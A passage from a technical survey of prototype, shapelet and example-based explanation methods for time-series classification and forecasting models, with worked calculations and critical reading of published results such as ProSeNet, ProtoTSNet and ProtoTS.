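| Gee and colleagues | Breathing segments from preterm infants, 3 classes | 10 | 82.3% | 81.4% without the diversity term |
| ProSeNet, by Ming and Qu | Single heartbeats, 5 classes | 23 | 97.7% | 98.0% for a recurrent network without prototypes |
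| PDFTime, by Song and colleagues | 10 multivariate datasets | 3 per class | 78.3% on average | 75.4% with an ordinary linear layer |

Gee and colleagues trained the network to detect bradycardia, a slowing of the heart, and apnea, a pause in breathing. They used images of the recordings because clinicians judge these events by eye. The severity classes overlap, and they found that with such data the learned prototypes tend to drift to the edges of the latent space and represent extreme cases. This leaves no prototype near the borderline cases, where the network makes most of its errors.

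To spread the prototypes out, they added a diversity term to the loss:

1 / (log(mean squared distance from each prototype to its nearest fellow) + ε)

Here ε is a small constant for numerical stability. With the term added, the prototypes in the ECG experiment covered all three classes in every run, which they had not always done before. Two prototypes for the most severe class showed different patterns, one with progressively longer gaps between heartbeats and the other with a single sudden gap. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because each figure in the table is the best result from three strengths of the term, and the 0.9-point difference on the breathing data is much smaller than the standard deviation of almost 4 points. At another strength, accuracy on the breathing data fell to 77.1%.

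The printed formula also has a weakness, because minimising the loss can favour near-duplicate prototypes. The term is about 0.22 when the mean squared distance is 100, but when the prototypes almost coincide and the mean is 0.01, the logarithm is negative and the term is about −0.22. ProSeNet avoids this by adding (d_min − distance)² for every pair of prototypes closer together than a chosen minimum d_min.

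Gee and colleagues found that using more prototypes raised accuracy but made the curves noisier. But on Ghods and Cook's three datasets, adding up to five extra prototypes made little difference. Ming and Qu suggest starting with one prototype per class and adding more until accuracy stops improving noticeably.

Every four passes through the training data, ProSeNet replaces each prototype vector with the latent vector of the nearest training sequence. Ming and Qu chose this projection step over a decoder because a decoder may produce meaningless sequences and takes a lot of computation to train. For the heartbeat data, they started with 30 prototypes and removed seven with small weights. Two independent cardiologists confirmed that the result was meaningful. Accuracy was nearly the same as without prototypes. Average recall rose from 89.3% to 92.6%, so the model missed fewer beats of a typical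 class, but average precision fell from 90.0% to 85.0%, so its labels for a typical class were wrong more often.

Ming and Qu also developed two ways to make prototypes more useful to people. The first, simplification, shortens a prototype by deleting one event at a time and keeping the versions whose latent vectors stay closest to the original's. On protein sequences, it cut the average length from 274.5 to 130.7 without significantly changing accuracy. They did not apply it to heartbeats. Deleting voltages from the middle of a beat would shift everything after them earlier, so a cardiologist could no longer read the intervals.

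Users can also create, revise or delete prototypes, after which training continues with their sequences fixed as prototypes. Ming and Qu tested this on restaurant reviews. Participants read a review and chose which of three prototypes expressed the most similar sentiment. Their most popular choice was the prototype the model rated most similar in 61.8% of cases before the editing and 68.2% afterwards. Ming and Qu did not test whether a cardiologist could improve an ECG model this way.

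PDFTime combines a modern encoder with a different way of learning prototypes. The prototypes begin as random vectors and then follow a moving average of the latent vectors of their own class, so the gradient of the loss never changes them directly. The score of a class combines the cosine similarities between the input's latent vector z and the K prototypes of that class:

score = log[exp(cos(z, p₁)/T) + … + exp(cos(z, p_K)/T)]

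The constant T controls how strongly the most similar prototype dominates. During training, the model keeps two levels of prototypes, the first with two per class and the second with three, but it uses only the second level to classify new series.

The comparison with an ordinary linear layer is the most useful result for judging prototypes, because both versions use the same encoder. Replacing the linear layer with the two-level prototype design raised average accuracy by 2.9 points. PDFTime also scored 1.4 points higher than the strongest competing model on the ten datasets, but that lead comes from two of them, on handwriting and road traffic. On the other eight, the competitor was slightly ahead on average.

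Song and colleagues also report an average accuracy of 94.6% on the 128 datasets of the UCR archive and first place on 80 of them. The count of first places is unreliable because rows in the detailed results appear to be out of order. For example, PDFTime's listed accuracy on the Trace dataset is 99.91%, which is impossible with 100 test series. That figure would fit the neighbouring dataset, TwoLeadECG, which has 1,139 test series. The competitors' results come from earlier publications, so differences in the training and test data may also have affected the comparison.

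### Prototypes for a finished classifier

A developer who already has an accurate classifier may not want to replace it with a prototype network. Obermair, Fuchs and colleagues (2022), in *Example or Prototype?*, therefore generate prototypes separately. They train an autoencoder (an encoder and a decoder without a classification layer) to reproduce the series. The loss also penalises prototypes that are too similar and reconstructions that change the finished classifier's output. K-means then clusters the latent vectors, and the decoder turns each cluster centre into a curve.

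Obermair and colleagues compared these decoded curves with real examples and with their own version of Gee and colleagues' network. They chose the real examples by clustering the trained classifier's internal vectors and taking the training series nearest to each cluster centre. They used 12 datasets and trained each model five times.

This version of Gee's network was often unstable. On household power data its accuracy averaged 78.7% (standard deviation 19.1 points), while an ordinary convolutional classifier reached 91.9% (standard deviation 0.8). Its mean accuracy was lower than the ordinary classifier's on seven of the 12 datasets, equal on two and higher on three. Obermair and colleagues attribute the failures to the combined objective, which requires the network to classify and explain at the same time. When training succeeded, the results were similar to the ordinary classifier's.

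They also asked people to classify series using the displays. The 73 participants in the analysis classified 79.3% correctly with the decoded curves, 73.8% with real examples and 67.2% with the prototypes of the Gee-style network. Clean curves may have helped people to see what distinguishes the classes. That is different from showing how the classifier works, because the classifier never compares an input with the decoded curves. Another network produces the curves, and its only connection to the classifier is the penalty on changed outputs.

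### Three things called a prototype

Li and colleagues note that "prototype" has several meanings. A cardiologist looking at a curve on a screen needs to know which of three objects the curve represents.

A prototype may simply be a training series that a person or an algorithm selected as typical, like the real examples in Obermair's comparison. The cardiologist can be sure that this heartbeat occurred, look up the patient's record and check the label. But she cannot conclude that the classifier uses the beat, because that depends on the model.

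In ProSeNet, the curve is a training series whose latent vector serves as the prototype. The cardiologist can therefore infer that the beat is real and, if the encoder has not changed since the last projection, that the model compares new inputs with the beat's latent vector. But, as with any latent neighbour, she can't tell which features of the beat matter, because the curve includes everything about one patient's heartbeat, even noise that the encoder may ignore. She also can't infer that the beat had an unusual influence on training. If a developer removed it and retrained the model, the projection might select a similar beat.

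Some developers, including Gee and colleagues, illustrate each prototype with the nearest training series without moving the prototype vector to it. The model then compares inputs with a point near the displayed series, and the caption should give the distance between the two.

Finally, a decoded vector may match no real series. In the networks of Li and Gee, it represents a point that the model uses, but the cardiologist sees this point only through the decoder, so features of the curve may come from the decoder and not from the classification. The decoded cars all had the same average colour, and Li and colleagues concluded that colour was unimportant to the network for determining the viewing angle. Another possible reason is that a decoder trained on squared error tends to average out details it can't predict. Similarly, a notch may be missing from a decoded heartbeat because it is irrelevant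 to the classifier or because the decoder smoothed it away.

The sketches by Ghods and Cook take this separation furthest. They don't show the curve of the original signal at all, and a prototype between two classes can appear as a blend of two drawings. A viewer can tell from such a blend that the prototype lies near a class boundary, but not what shape the signals there have.

PDFTime's prototypes are averages of latent vectors, so they may not match any training series. The model also has no decoder to convert them back into series. Song and colleagues plot the prototypes beside original series, but the plotted curves are not necessarily recordings. For comparison, the evaluation framework in *From Confusion to Clarity* requires a prototype to be identical to a data item or to resemble one closely.

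### The encoder remains unexplained

Suppose most of a hospital's recordings of abnormal heartbeats came from one machine that adds a faint hum. An encoder could learn to represent the hum, since it helps to predict the label. A normal beat from the same machine would then lie close to an abnormal prototype, and the network would misclassify it. A cardiologist comparing the two beats would look for a medical similarity, although the network matched them because of the hum. "Close to this prototype" correctly describes the calculation but doesn't explain why the beats are close.

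Ghods and Cook agree that prototypes are not interpretable on their own, because the network measures distance in a flexible latent space. They give this as a reason to add pictures, which make the class easier to recognise but do not explain the distance either.

Defenders of prototype networks answer that explaining a finished network with a separate method is worse. Li and colleagues argue that such a method may produce several convincing but conflicting explanations, none of which is the real reason for the output. A prototype network shows the user the same distances it uses to determine the class. *From Confusion to Clarity* goes further and treats the explanation as complete by design, calling it "equivalent to the model itself".

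This stronger claim holds only if the explanation includes the encoder, and no cardiologist can read the encoder's thousands of parameters. Showing one or two prototypes also leaves out the other distances and their weights, which decided the outcome in the heartbeat example. Li and colleagues claim only that users can partially trace how the network reaches a classification. Song and colleagues claim a "lossless link" between the model's reasoning and the physical signal, but they list as a limitation that the extraction of temporal features "remains implicit".

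The weaker defence is sound. Both kinds of classifier end in a weighted sum, but a prototype network sums distances or similarities to points that a developer can display, while an ordinary classifier sums latent coordinates that have no readable meaning. This makes the prototype network's last step easier to understand, though most of the separation between classes may happen before it. PDFTime's encoder reached 75.4% with an ordinary linear layer, so it must already have separated many of the classes without prototypes.

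The prototypes make the encoder easier to test. An engineer who suspects the recorder can add the hum to a clean normal beat and check whether the encoder places it closer to the abnormal prototypes. If so, the encoder responds to the hum. A cardiologist can also review all 23 of ProSeNet's heartbeat prototypes before anyone uses the model, whereas reviewing all 87,000 training beats would be impractical. That review can uncover a mislabelled or implausible prototype, but not the hum if the displayed trace is too coarse to show it.

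## Prototypes that stand for parts of a series, and shapelets

A cardiologist shown two whole heartbeats side by side has to guess which stretch made the classifier match them. The disorder may appear in only 20 of a beat's 200 voltage readings, but a distance computed over the whole beat also counts differences in the other 180. Shapelets and prototypical parts narrow the example to a short stretch, so the explanation becomes "this part of the input resembles that part of a training series".

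### Choosing a stretch by information gain

Ye and Keogh introduced shapelets in *Time Series Shapelets* (2009), informally defining them as subsequences that are "in some sense maximally representative of a class". They wanted a classifier that, unlike nearest neighbours, does not have to store and search the whole training set, and that also gives some insight into the data.

To compare a shapelet with a longer series, a program slides the shapelet along the series, computes the distance at every position and keeps the smallest. The table shows this for six short series and two candidate shapelets of three steps each, both taken from the first series. The distances are sums of squared differences, without rescaling.

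| Series | Label | Distance to 0, 2, 0 | Distance to 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 0, 1, 1, 1 | Abnormal | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 2, 1 | Abnormal | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 3, 0, 1, 1 | Abnormal | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | Normal | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Normal | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 | Normal | 5 | 2 |

Lines and colleagues describe how Ye and Keogh score a candidate: they sort the series by distance and look for the cut with the greatest information gain. The gain is the entropy of the whole set minus the average entropy of the two sides, weighted by their size. For a group in which a share p of the series is abnormal, the entropy is

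−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit for an even mixture and 0 for a group with a single label. The six series start at 1 bit. For the spike 0, 2, 0, a cut at 1.5 separates all the abnormal series from the normal ones, so the gain is 1 bit. For the flat stretch 1, 1, 1, the best cut lies between 1 and 2. It leaves three abnormal and two normal series together, with an entropy of 0.97, so the gain is only 0.19. The program therefore chooses the spike.

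Comparing whole series would not have revealed this pattern. Because the spikes occur at different times, the first series is closer to two normal series (Euclidean distance 1.73) than to the other abnormal ones (2.24 or more).

Ye and Keogh use the chosen shapelet and its cut as the first node of a decision tree, then repeat the search within each branch. A cardiologist can follow a heartbeat through the tree and see where each shapelet fits best. Every shapelet is a real stretch of a training series, and the program compares it directly with the measured values, so the display shows everything used in the comparison. However, the smallest distance doesn't include where the match occurred, so the tree can miss a difference in timing, as DTW can.

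Searching for shapelets takes a lot of computation. *Learning Interpretable Shapelets for Time Series Classification through Adversarial Regularization* (Wang, Emonet and colleagues, 2019) reports that the computation is proportional to n²T⁴ for n training series of length T, so doubling the length multiplies it by 16. The paper also notes that a faster search on simplified series lost accuracy.

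### Learned shapelets that match no recording

Grabocka, Schilling and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Time-Series Shapelets*, avoid the search by treating the values of a shapelet as parameters. They train these by gradient descent together with a logistic regression, which classifies a series from its distances to the shapelets. On 28 datasets, the method did significantly better than 13 alternatives.

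The classification loss is lower for shapelets that separate the classes well, whether or not they look like the data. In the six series above, the spike 0, 2, 0 leaves a gap of 1 between the distances to the farthest abnormal series and the nearest normal one. The exaggerated spike −1, 3, −1 lies at distances of 2 to 6 from the abnormal series and 9 to 14 from the normal ones, so the gap is 3. Gradient descent may well learn the exaggerated spike, but a cardiologist would not find that shape in the recordings, because none of the six series contains a negative value.

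Wang and colleagues found that learned shapelets often differ from real stretches in this way, and proposed a repair. Their classifier is a network with one convolutional layer, whose filters serve as the shapelets. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the filters from real subsequences. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Adjust the classifier, including its filters, to classify the series better.
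2. Adjust the discriminator to separate filters from real subsequences better.
3. Adjust the filters so that the discriminator mistakes them for real ones.

Accuracy on the standard benchmarks stayed comparable with that of similar methods. The third step is a soft constraint, so a filter may look realistic without matching any particular recording. The network also multiplies filter and series point by point and adds up the products instead of computing a distance, so even a realistic filter may not respond most strongly to stretches that look like it. For example, the filter 0, 2, 0 scores 4 on an identical stretch but 10 on the flat stretch 5, 5, 5.

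Another fix is to select shapelets from a pool of candidates. The survey *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) describes how ShapeNet maps candidates of different lengths into one latent space and then keeps the most representative ones.

Even realistic shapelets can explain a single classification badly if the model needs many of them. In *INSHAPE*, Lee, Lee and Lee (2026) tested three earlier methods, including ShapeNet, on the 128 datasets of the UCR archive. The methods averaged between 63% and 74% accuracy with all their shapelets, but only between 34% and 42% with the three most heavily weighted. The full sets overlapped heavily and covered 89% to 99% of each series. Showing only three shapelets would omit most of what these classifiers rely on, while showing all of them would highlight nearly the whole series.

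INSHAPE first cuts each individual series wherever its statistical behaviour changes. A selector network then keeps or drops each segment, and a classifier receives the series with the dropped segments set to zero. The selector kept 2.4 segments per series on average, and the classifier reached 84.1% accuracy on the same archive. The kept segments still covered about half of each series, and the choice of segments may itself carry information about the class.

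These segments are also parts of the input, so on their own they amount to feature attribution. To obtain examples, Lee and colleagues cluster the segments from all training series under an approximate form of DTW and use the cluster centres as shared shapelets. Replacing every segment with its nearest shared shapelet lowered accuracy on 18 datasets from 86.8% to 81.5%.

### From image patches to stretches of a series

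Prototypical parts come from ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues presented in 2019. It adapts the basic prototype network, in which each prototype stands for a whole input, so that a bird's beak, for example, can be a prototype by itself. Huang, Guo and Luk (2025), in *ProtoPGTN*, summarise how it works. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of latent vectors, and each prototype is a small patch of such vectors. The model compares the prototype with every patch of the same size and converts each squared distance d² into a similarity:

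log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

Here ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for a perfect match, 0.7 for d² = 1 and 0.1 for d² = 9, so only close matches score highly. The model keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, and a final linear layer turns these values into class scores. Like ProSeNet, ProtoPNet projects its prototypes onto training data, here the nearest latent patches.

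For time series, a sequence replaces the two-dimensional grid, so a prototype slides along one axis as a shapelet does, but over latent vectors instead of measurements.

### ProtoTSNet and its separate channels

The red, green and blue channels of a photograph belong together, but a hospital recording may combine informative channels with others that contain mostly noise. *ProtoTSNet*, by Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa, therefore changes the encoder so that it does not mix all channels from the start. The model classifies a multivariate series as follows:

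1. It makes 32 copies of the series. In each copy, a fixed random mask keeps a certain share of the channels and sets the others to zero. With 12 channels and a share of 0.5, each copy keeps six.
2. A separate small convolutional encoder processes each copy and returns one latent value per time step.
3. A mixing layer combines the 32 values at each time step into 32 new ones by weighted sums.
4. Each prototype, a block of latent vectors covering L time steps, slides along the result. The model keeps its highest similarity, using ProtoPNet's formula.
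5. A linear layer turns the similarities into class scores.

The masks and mixing weights also yield an importance score for each input channel. Let δᵢₘ be 1 if copy i keeps channel m and 0 otherwise, and let wᵢⱼ be the weight from encoder i to mixed value j. The importance of channel m is

Σⱼ |Σᵢ δᵢₘ wᵢⱼ|

On synthetic data with two informative channels and one irrelevant one, the irrelevant channel received the lowest score. But the score is only a rough guide. It ignores the weights inside the encoders, so a useless channel scores higher if it shares a copy with a useful one. Weights of opposite sign can also cancel, which makes a channel that the model uses look unimportant. The score also describes the model as a whole, so a cardiologist cannot use it to learn which electrode mattered for a particular prototype.

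Training starts with the encoder, which learns to reconstruct the series as part of an autoencoder. The main phase then runs for four cycles. Each cycle ends by replacing every prototype with the closest latent stretch from the training set, then adjusting only the final linear layer. Because the encoder doesn't change after the last replacement, each finished prototype is exactly the latent version of a real stretch. The latent sequence has as many steps as the series, so a prototype taken from latent steps 41 to 60 can be traced to measurements 41 to 60 of a known recording.

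As in the basic prototype network, one term in the loss pulls each training series towards a prototype, but here the prototype must be from the series' own class. Another term pushes the series away from prototypes of other classes. A penalty on negative weights in the final layer discourages reasoning of the form "abnormal, because it does not resemble the normal prototype". When Małkus and colleagues made this penalty strong enough to remove nearly all negative weights, the explanations became simpler but accuracy fell.

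On Libras, a dataset of hand movements from Brazilian Sign Language, the model reached 90.1% accuracy. One prototype represented a single arch in the movement, and the model recognised the sign even when the signer drew the arch imperfectly. In the synthetic data, the classes differed only in the first 40 of 100 time steps. The model classified every series correctly, yet one prototype included a long section from the uninformative part. A small piece of the informative part was enough to tell the classes apart, so the prototype did not have to stay within it. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the whole highlighted section as meaningful.

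Małkus and colleagues compared eight classifiers on the 30 multivariate datasets of the UEA archive. The table shows five of them:

| Classifier | Kind of explanation | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | None | 2.73 |
| LITEMVTime | Post hoc | 3.03 |
| ProtoTSNet | Prototypical parts | 3.90 |
| Shapelet-based classifier | Shapelets | 4.43 |
| PETSC | Frequent patterns | 5.30 |

ProtoTSNet ranked best of the three classifiers with built-in explanations, but its lead over the shapelet method is doubtful because the ranking put the shapelet method last on five datasets where it couldn't finish within the available computing resources. On the other 25 datasets, the shapelet method was more accurate on 13 and ProtoTSNet on 11, with one tie. The largest difference was on EthanolConcentration, a dataset of light spectra of bottled alcohol, where the shapelet method reached 75.7%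 and ProtoTSNet 29.4%. Prototypical parts therefore seem about as accurate as shapelets, and they can handle some datasets that are too large for a shapelet search.

Małkus and colleagues chose the prototype length L for each dataset by cross-validation, from 1% to 100% of the series. On ten of the 30 datasets, the chosen length was the entire series, so the viewer again has to guess which part matters.

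### ProtoPGTN and the cost of comparison

Comparing every prototype with every stretch takes time and memory, especially for long series or many channels. ProtoPGTN saves this work by giving up the sliding comparison:

1. One transformer encoder relates the time steps to one another, and a second relates the channels. (A transformer computes how strongly each element of a sequence should draw on every other element.)
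2. A gate weights the two results, and a linear layer compresses them into a single vector of 128 numbers.
3. The model computes the cosine similarity between this vector and five prototype vectors per class.
4. A linear layer turns the similarities into class scores.

Every fifth pass through the training data, the program replaces each prototype with the vector of the most similar training series.

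Each prototype encodes a whole series, as does the vector in step 2, although Huang and colleagues describe the prototypes as representative subsequences. Their display shows short windows, such as time steps 30 to 60 of channel 5 from one training recording, for a prototype in a dataset of speech movements. For a test series, it pairs such windows with similarity scores of about 0.96. But each score measures the similarity between two complete nine-channel recordings, and its calculation does not single out the 30 steps shown.

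Huang and colleagues compared the computing requirements of ProtoPGTN with those of ProtoPLSTM, an earlier prototype model with convolutional and recurrent layers. Most of the reduction comes from datasets with many channels. On heart sounds with 61 channels, ProtoPGTN used 263 MB of memory and ProtoPLSTM used 11,777 MB, about 45 times as much. The paper also reports factors of up to 3,649, but these are based on estimates of what ProtoPLSTM would need, and the figure in its abstract is "up to 200×".

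Results on long series are mixed. On EthanolConcentration, with 1,751 steps and three channels, ProtoPGTN trained about 12 times faster per pass but used only a fifth less memory. On Haptics, with 1,092 steps and one channel, it was slower, at 1.93 seconds per pass compared with 1.54. Its first encoder relates every time step to every other, so doubling the length quadruples the number of pairs. Huang and colleagues suggest more efficient forms of attention as future work.

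The two prototype models did not differ significantly in accuracy on multivariate data, but ProtoPGTN was more accurate on univariate data. Using prototypes reduced accuracy on many datasets. Huang and colleagues also tested ProtoPGTN's transformer with an ordinary linear layer instead of prototypes, and with prototypes compared by Euclidean distance. The version with the linear layer was the most accurate of the three on 20 of 35 multivariate datasets. On road traffic data, its accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 52.6% for ProtoPGTN.

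### The receptive-field problem

The receptive field of a latent vector is the set of input points that can affect it. In a convolutional encoder, each layer combines several neighbouring steps, so the field widens with every layer. If the layers have filter widths k₁, k₂ and so on, and each filter moves one step at a time, then one latent vector draws on

R = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1) + …

time points, and a latent patch of L steps draws on L + R − 1. With three layers of widths 9, 7 and 5, R is 19. A prototype of 20 latent steps then depends on 38 measurements, but a display of the matching 20 steps shows only about half of them.

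The hidden points can decide the match. Suppose an encoder replaces each value with the sum of itself and its two neighbours. Consider steps 2 to 4 of two series:

- 5, **0, 1, 0**, 5 has the latent patch 6, 1, 6
- 0, **0, 1, 0**, 0 has the latent patch 1, 1, 1

A cardiologist who sees only the stretches in bold would call them identical, but their latent patches are far apart (d² = 50). Two stretches that look different can also match because of what surrounds them.

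The problem is most serious for short prototypes. On DuckDuckGeese, a dataset of bird calls, ProtoTSNet was far more accurate than every competitor, at 68.8% compared with 52.0% for ROCKET. The chosen prototype length was 1% of 270 steps, or about three steps, but an encoder with the three layers above would draw on 21. ProtoTSNet's mapping back to the series is meant to account for the receptive field, but the experiments do not measure how much the points outside a displayed stretch contribute.

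In ProtoPGTN, the receptive field is the whole series because the encoders can relate any time step to any other, so a prototype that stands for one stretch may also depend on points outside it. Shapelets compared directly with raw measurements avoid this problem. So do the filters of Wang and colleagues, because each output of a single convolutional layer depends only on as many points as the filter is wide. However, such models can use the context around a stretch only by making the stretch longer.

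An engineer could display the full receptive field in a paler colour around the prototype. This may overstate how much context the match depends on, because points near the edge of the field often have little effect. A more informative test is to change the measurements outside the displayed stretch and recompute the similarity. If the similarity barely changes, the displayed stretch is adequate for that match.

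### Local patterns in their context

A pattern's meaning sometimes depends on its surroundings. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flat segment, which is expected after a quiet interval but surprising after a spike. A shapelet treats both segments the same. The paper's model, ConceptTime, describes each segment by how it differs from a forecast based on the preceding signal.

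First, a transformer learns to predict the next value of the series as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the developers then freeze it. The surprise at a value x is

½ [log σ² + (x − μ)² / σ²]

averaged over the channels. Suppose the signal is at 0 after a quiet interval, when the forecaster expected 0 with a variance of 0.25. The surprise is −0.7. If the signal is at 0 after a spike, when the forecaster expected 2 with the same variance, the surprise is 7.3.

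ConceptTime cuts the series into a fixed number of segments, each 8 to 40 steps long, placing the boundaries where the total surprise is greatest. It summarises each segment with numbers such as the average forecast, the shape of the forecast errors and the moment of greatest surprise. A clustering algorithm groups these summaries into concepts, typically 8 to 32, without using class labels. A small classifier predicts the class from the sequence of concepts. The training segments nearest a concept's centre serve as its examples.

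The table compares its accuracy with that of ProSeNet, the whole-series prototype network, and MiniRocket, a fast classifier without built-in explanations:

| Data | ConceptTime | ProSeNet | MiniRocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activities | 88.9% | 84.1% | 97.3% |
| Epileptic seizures | 98.4% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Sleep stages | 78.2% | 61.3% | 85.9% |
| Ten UEA datasets, on average | 71.8% | 52.6% | 73.8% |

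Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the gains to describing segments by their departure from the forecast instead of by their shape. To support this, they kept the segments of the activity data fixed and changed only the summaries. Averages of the forecast and its variance gave 87.7% accuracy, while the shape of the raw signal gave 42.7%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of context, because the average forecast for a slowly changing signal is close to the signal's own average, and a motion sensor's average reading alone can help distinguish lying from standing. On the seizure data, the same change made a difference of only 1.8 points.

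ConceptTime addresses the problems that identical shapes can mean different things and that a fixed segment length may cut a pattern in half, but it does not solve the receptive-field problem. The forecaster can use the entire preceding signal, so a segment shown alone omits part of what determined its concept. Segments of the same concept can also look quite different, as in some of the seizure recordings. To judge why two of them belong together, a viewer would need to see the signal before each segment and the forecast that the segment matched or deviated from.

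## Examples and prototypes for forecasting models

Prototype classifiers, shapelets and nearest unlike neighbours all depend on class labels. A load forecasting model instead outputs a curve, such as 24 hourly values for tomorrow, and these curves have no labels to group them by.

A forecast may also depend on inputs that describe the future. For example, a grid operator knows in advance whether tomorrow is a holiday and has a temperature forecast. If two weeks have identical demand but a holiday follows only one of them, the forecasts should differ. A neighbour search that compares only past demand would treat the two weeks as identical.

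People also want to understand the forecast's overall shape. *ProtoTS* gives the example of a load curve with peaks at noon, in the afternoon and at night, each lower than the one before. Explaining each forecast hour separately does not show why the day has this pattern. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds that methods for verifying a model's behaviour deal almost exclusively with classification. It also reports that the built-in explanations of existing interpretable forecasters had poor faithfulness, although the paper studies feature attribution, not examples.

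### A forecast as a weighted sum of curves

Each prototype in ProtoTS pairs a latent vector with an output curve. The model produces a forecast in four steps:

1. It turns each time step into a vector. For past steps, the vector combines demand, weather and calendar information. For future steps, it contains only the weather forecast and the calendar.
2. It passes these vectors through narrow layers, called a bottleneck, which are meant to filter out irrelevant information. It then condenses the whole sequence into one latent vector z.
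3. It computes the distance dᵢ from z to the latent vector of each prototype and converts the distances into weights with the softmax function: wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ) / [exp(−d₁) + … + exp(−d_N)].
4. It multiplies each prototype's curve by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a model has two prototypes, and z lies at distance 1 from the first and 2 from the second. With invented demand values for four parts of the day, the calculation is:

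| | Weight | Night | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday curve | 0.73 | 40 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Holiday curve | 0.27 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 65 |
| Forecast | | 37.3 | 61.9 | 56.0 | 54.0 |

The workday curve contributes 51.2 of the 61.9 units forecast for the morning, and the holiday curve contributes 10.8 (the parts add up to the total before rounding). An operator can therefore see how much each prototype adds to the forecast, in the same units.

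The weights depend only on the difference between the distances. If z lay at distances 11 and 12, the weights and the forecast would be the same, although the input would resemble neither prototype. A display should therefore include the distances as well as the weights.

Training minimises the forecast error plus a penalty on the entropy of the weights. The penalty is smallest when one prototype has all the weight, so it favours forecasts that use only a few prototypes.

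ProtoTS first trains with a few coarse prototypes until the model converges. It then splits some of them into finer ones, each with its own latent vector and curve. A second softmax divides each original prototype's weight among the finer ones. If the holiday prototype above splits into Spring Festival (Chinese New Year) and other holidays, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the Spring Festival curve gets a weight of 0.27 × 0.9 ≈ 0.24.

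The program computes the forecast error for each training window and assigns that error to the few prototypes most similar to the window. It then splits the prototypes with the highest average error, since their curves describe their windows poorly.

### How accurate ProtoTS is, and why

The main test uses three years of simulated electricity demand in four regions, at 15-minute intervals, with 22 additional inputs such as temperature and holidays. The model receives four days of data and forecasts the next day. Its mean absolute error was 0.106, compared with 0.134 for TiDE, the best of the eight other forecasters. On real electricity prices from five markets, its error was 0.218, compared with 0.238 for the next best model, TimeXer.

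On the load data, ProtoTS beat TiDE by only 0.002 in two of the four regions, so nearly all of its advantage comes from the other two.

The prototypes may not be the main reason for the model's accuracy. Removing the split into coarse and fine prototypes raised the average error on the load data only from 0.106 to 0.110. Removing the bottleneck raised it to 0.143, which is worse than TiDE's error. The researchers did not test the same network with an ordinary output layer, so it is unclear whether the prototypes improve or reduce accuracy.

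*ProtoTS* acknowledges that its method is less suited to series without repeating patterns, because they need more prototypes, which makes the model harder to interpret. On exchange-rate data, the method's mean squared error was 0.380, compared with 0.354 for DLinear, a simple linear model.

The researchers also tested whether expert knowledge could improve the model. In one region, they split the Spring Festival prototype by hand, because they expected demand before the festival to differ from demand during it. The mean squared error of forecasts for the festival period fell from 0.099 to 0.090, averaged over five random seeds. This is weak evidence for expert editing, because three years of data contain only about three Spring Festivals. They also did not compare the expert's split with an arbitrary one, which would also have given the model an extra curve to fit.

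### Curves that are not past days

ProtoTS learns its output curves directly, as free parameters. Unlike ProSeNet, it has no step that replaces a prototype with a training example. The researchers chose names such as "Spring Festival" after looking at the curves and the conditions under which each was active.

A prototype curve may be more extreme than any recorded day. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so at every hour the forecast lies between the lowest and highest prototype curves. Suppose the highest recorded peak is 90, and on that day the model gives the summer curve a weight of 0.9 and another curve, whose value at the peak hour is 50, a weight of 0.1. To reproduce the peak, the summer curve has to reach 94.4, above any recorded demand. An operator can therefore treat the summer curve as a component of the forecast, but not as a typical summer day.

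A developer who wants to show real days can add the training windows for which the model gives a prototype the most weight. These windows would show when the model uses the curve, but the model does not compute the forecast from them. As in prototype classifiers, the encoder also remains unexplained, so the display does not show whether the holiday curve received its weight because of the calendar or the demand in the preceding days.

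### Choosing real windows to summarise a forecaster

INSIGHTS, a method by Eini Porat and colleagues, selects a small set of real windows and shows the model's forecasts beside the measured values, so that a person can judge how the model generally behaves. It works with any forecasting model because it needs no access to the model's internals.

Utility functions score how important each time point is, usually from the window around it. Eini Porat and colleagues provide three:

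- Trend: the squared slope of the window, multiplied by one weight if the values rise and another if they fall.
- Range: a score that increases as a value leaves the normal range and then levels off, so that extreme values do not dominate.
- Sudden change: the squared difference between the slope of the window and the slope of the points leading up to it.

For a blood pressure forecaster, a clinician might give falls three times the weight of rises. A slope of 2 units per step then scores 4 if the pressure rises and 12 if it falls. If the pressure was steady beforehand, the score for sudden change is 4 either way.

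The program ranks all time points separately by each function and takes the highest-scoring window from one ranking. It then cycles through the rankings, each time shortlisting several high-scoring candidates that do not overlap the windows already chosen. It measures the candidates' DTW distances from those windows and adds the candidate farthest from its nearest chosen window. DTW treats two surges that differ only in timing as similar, so the program is less likely to show both. Users can also ask for some windows of median importance to see how the model handles ordinary stretches.

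### The event-capture test

Besides interviews and a user study, Eini Porat and colleagues tested whether INSIGHTS finds important events. They used 1,000 synthetic series of 500 steps each, containing four types of event: gradual developments, two kinds of sudden surge, and values outside the normal range. They compared INSIGHTS with random choice and two general methods for selecting examples, MMD-critic and ProtoDash.

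MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo introduced in 2016, looks for prototypes that together have nearly the same distribution as the data. It measures the mismatch by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a similarity function k, the squared MMD is

mean k(data, data) − 2 × mean k(data, prototypes) + mean k(prototypes, prototypes)

where each mean covers all pairs. The middle term rewards prototypes that are close to many data items, and the last one penalises prototypes that are close to each other. The method then adds "criticisms", which are items from the regions that the prototypes represent worst.

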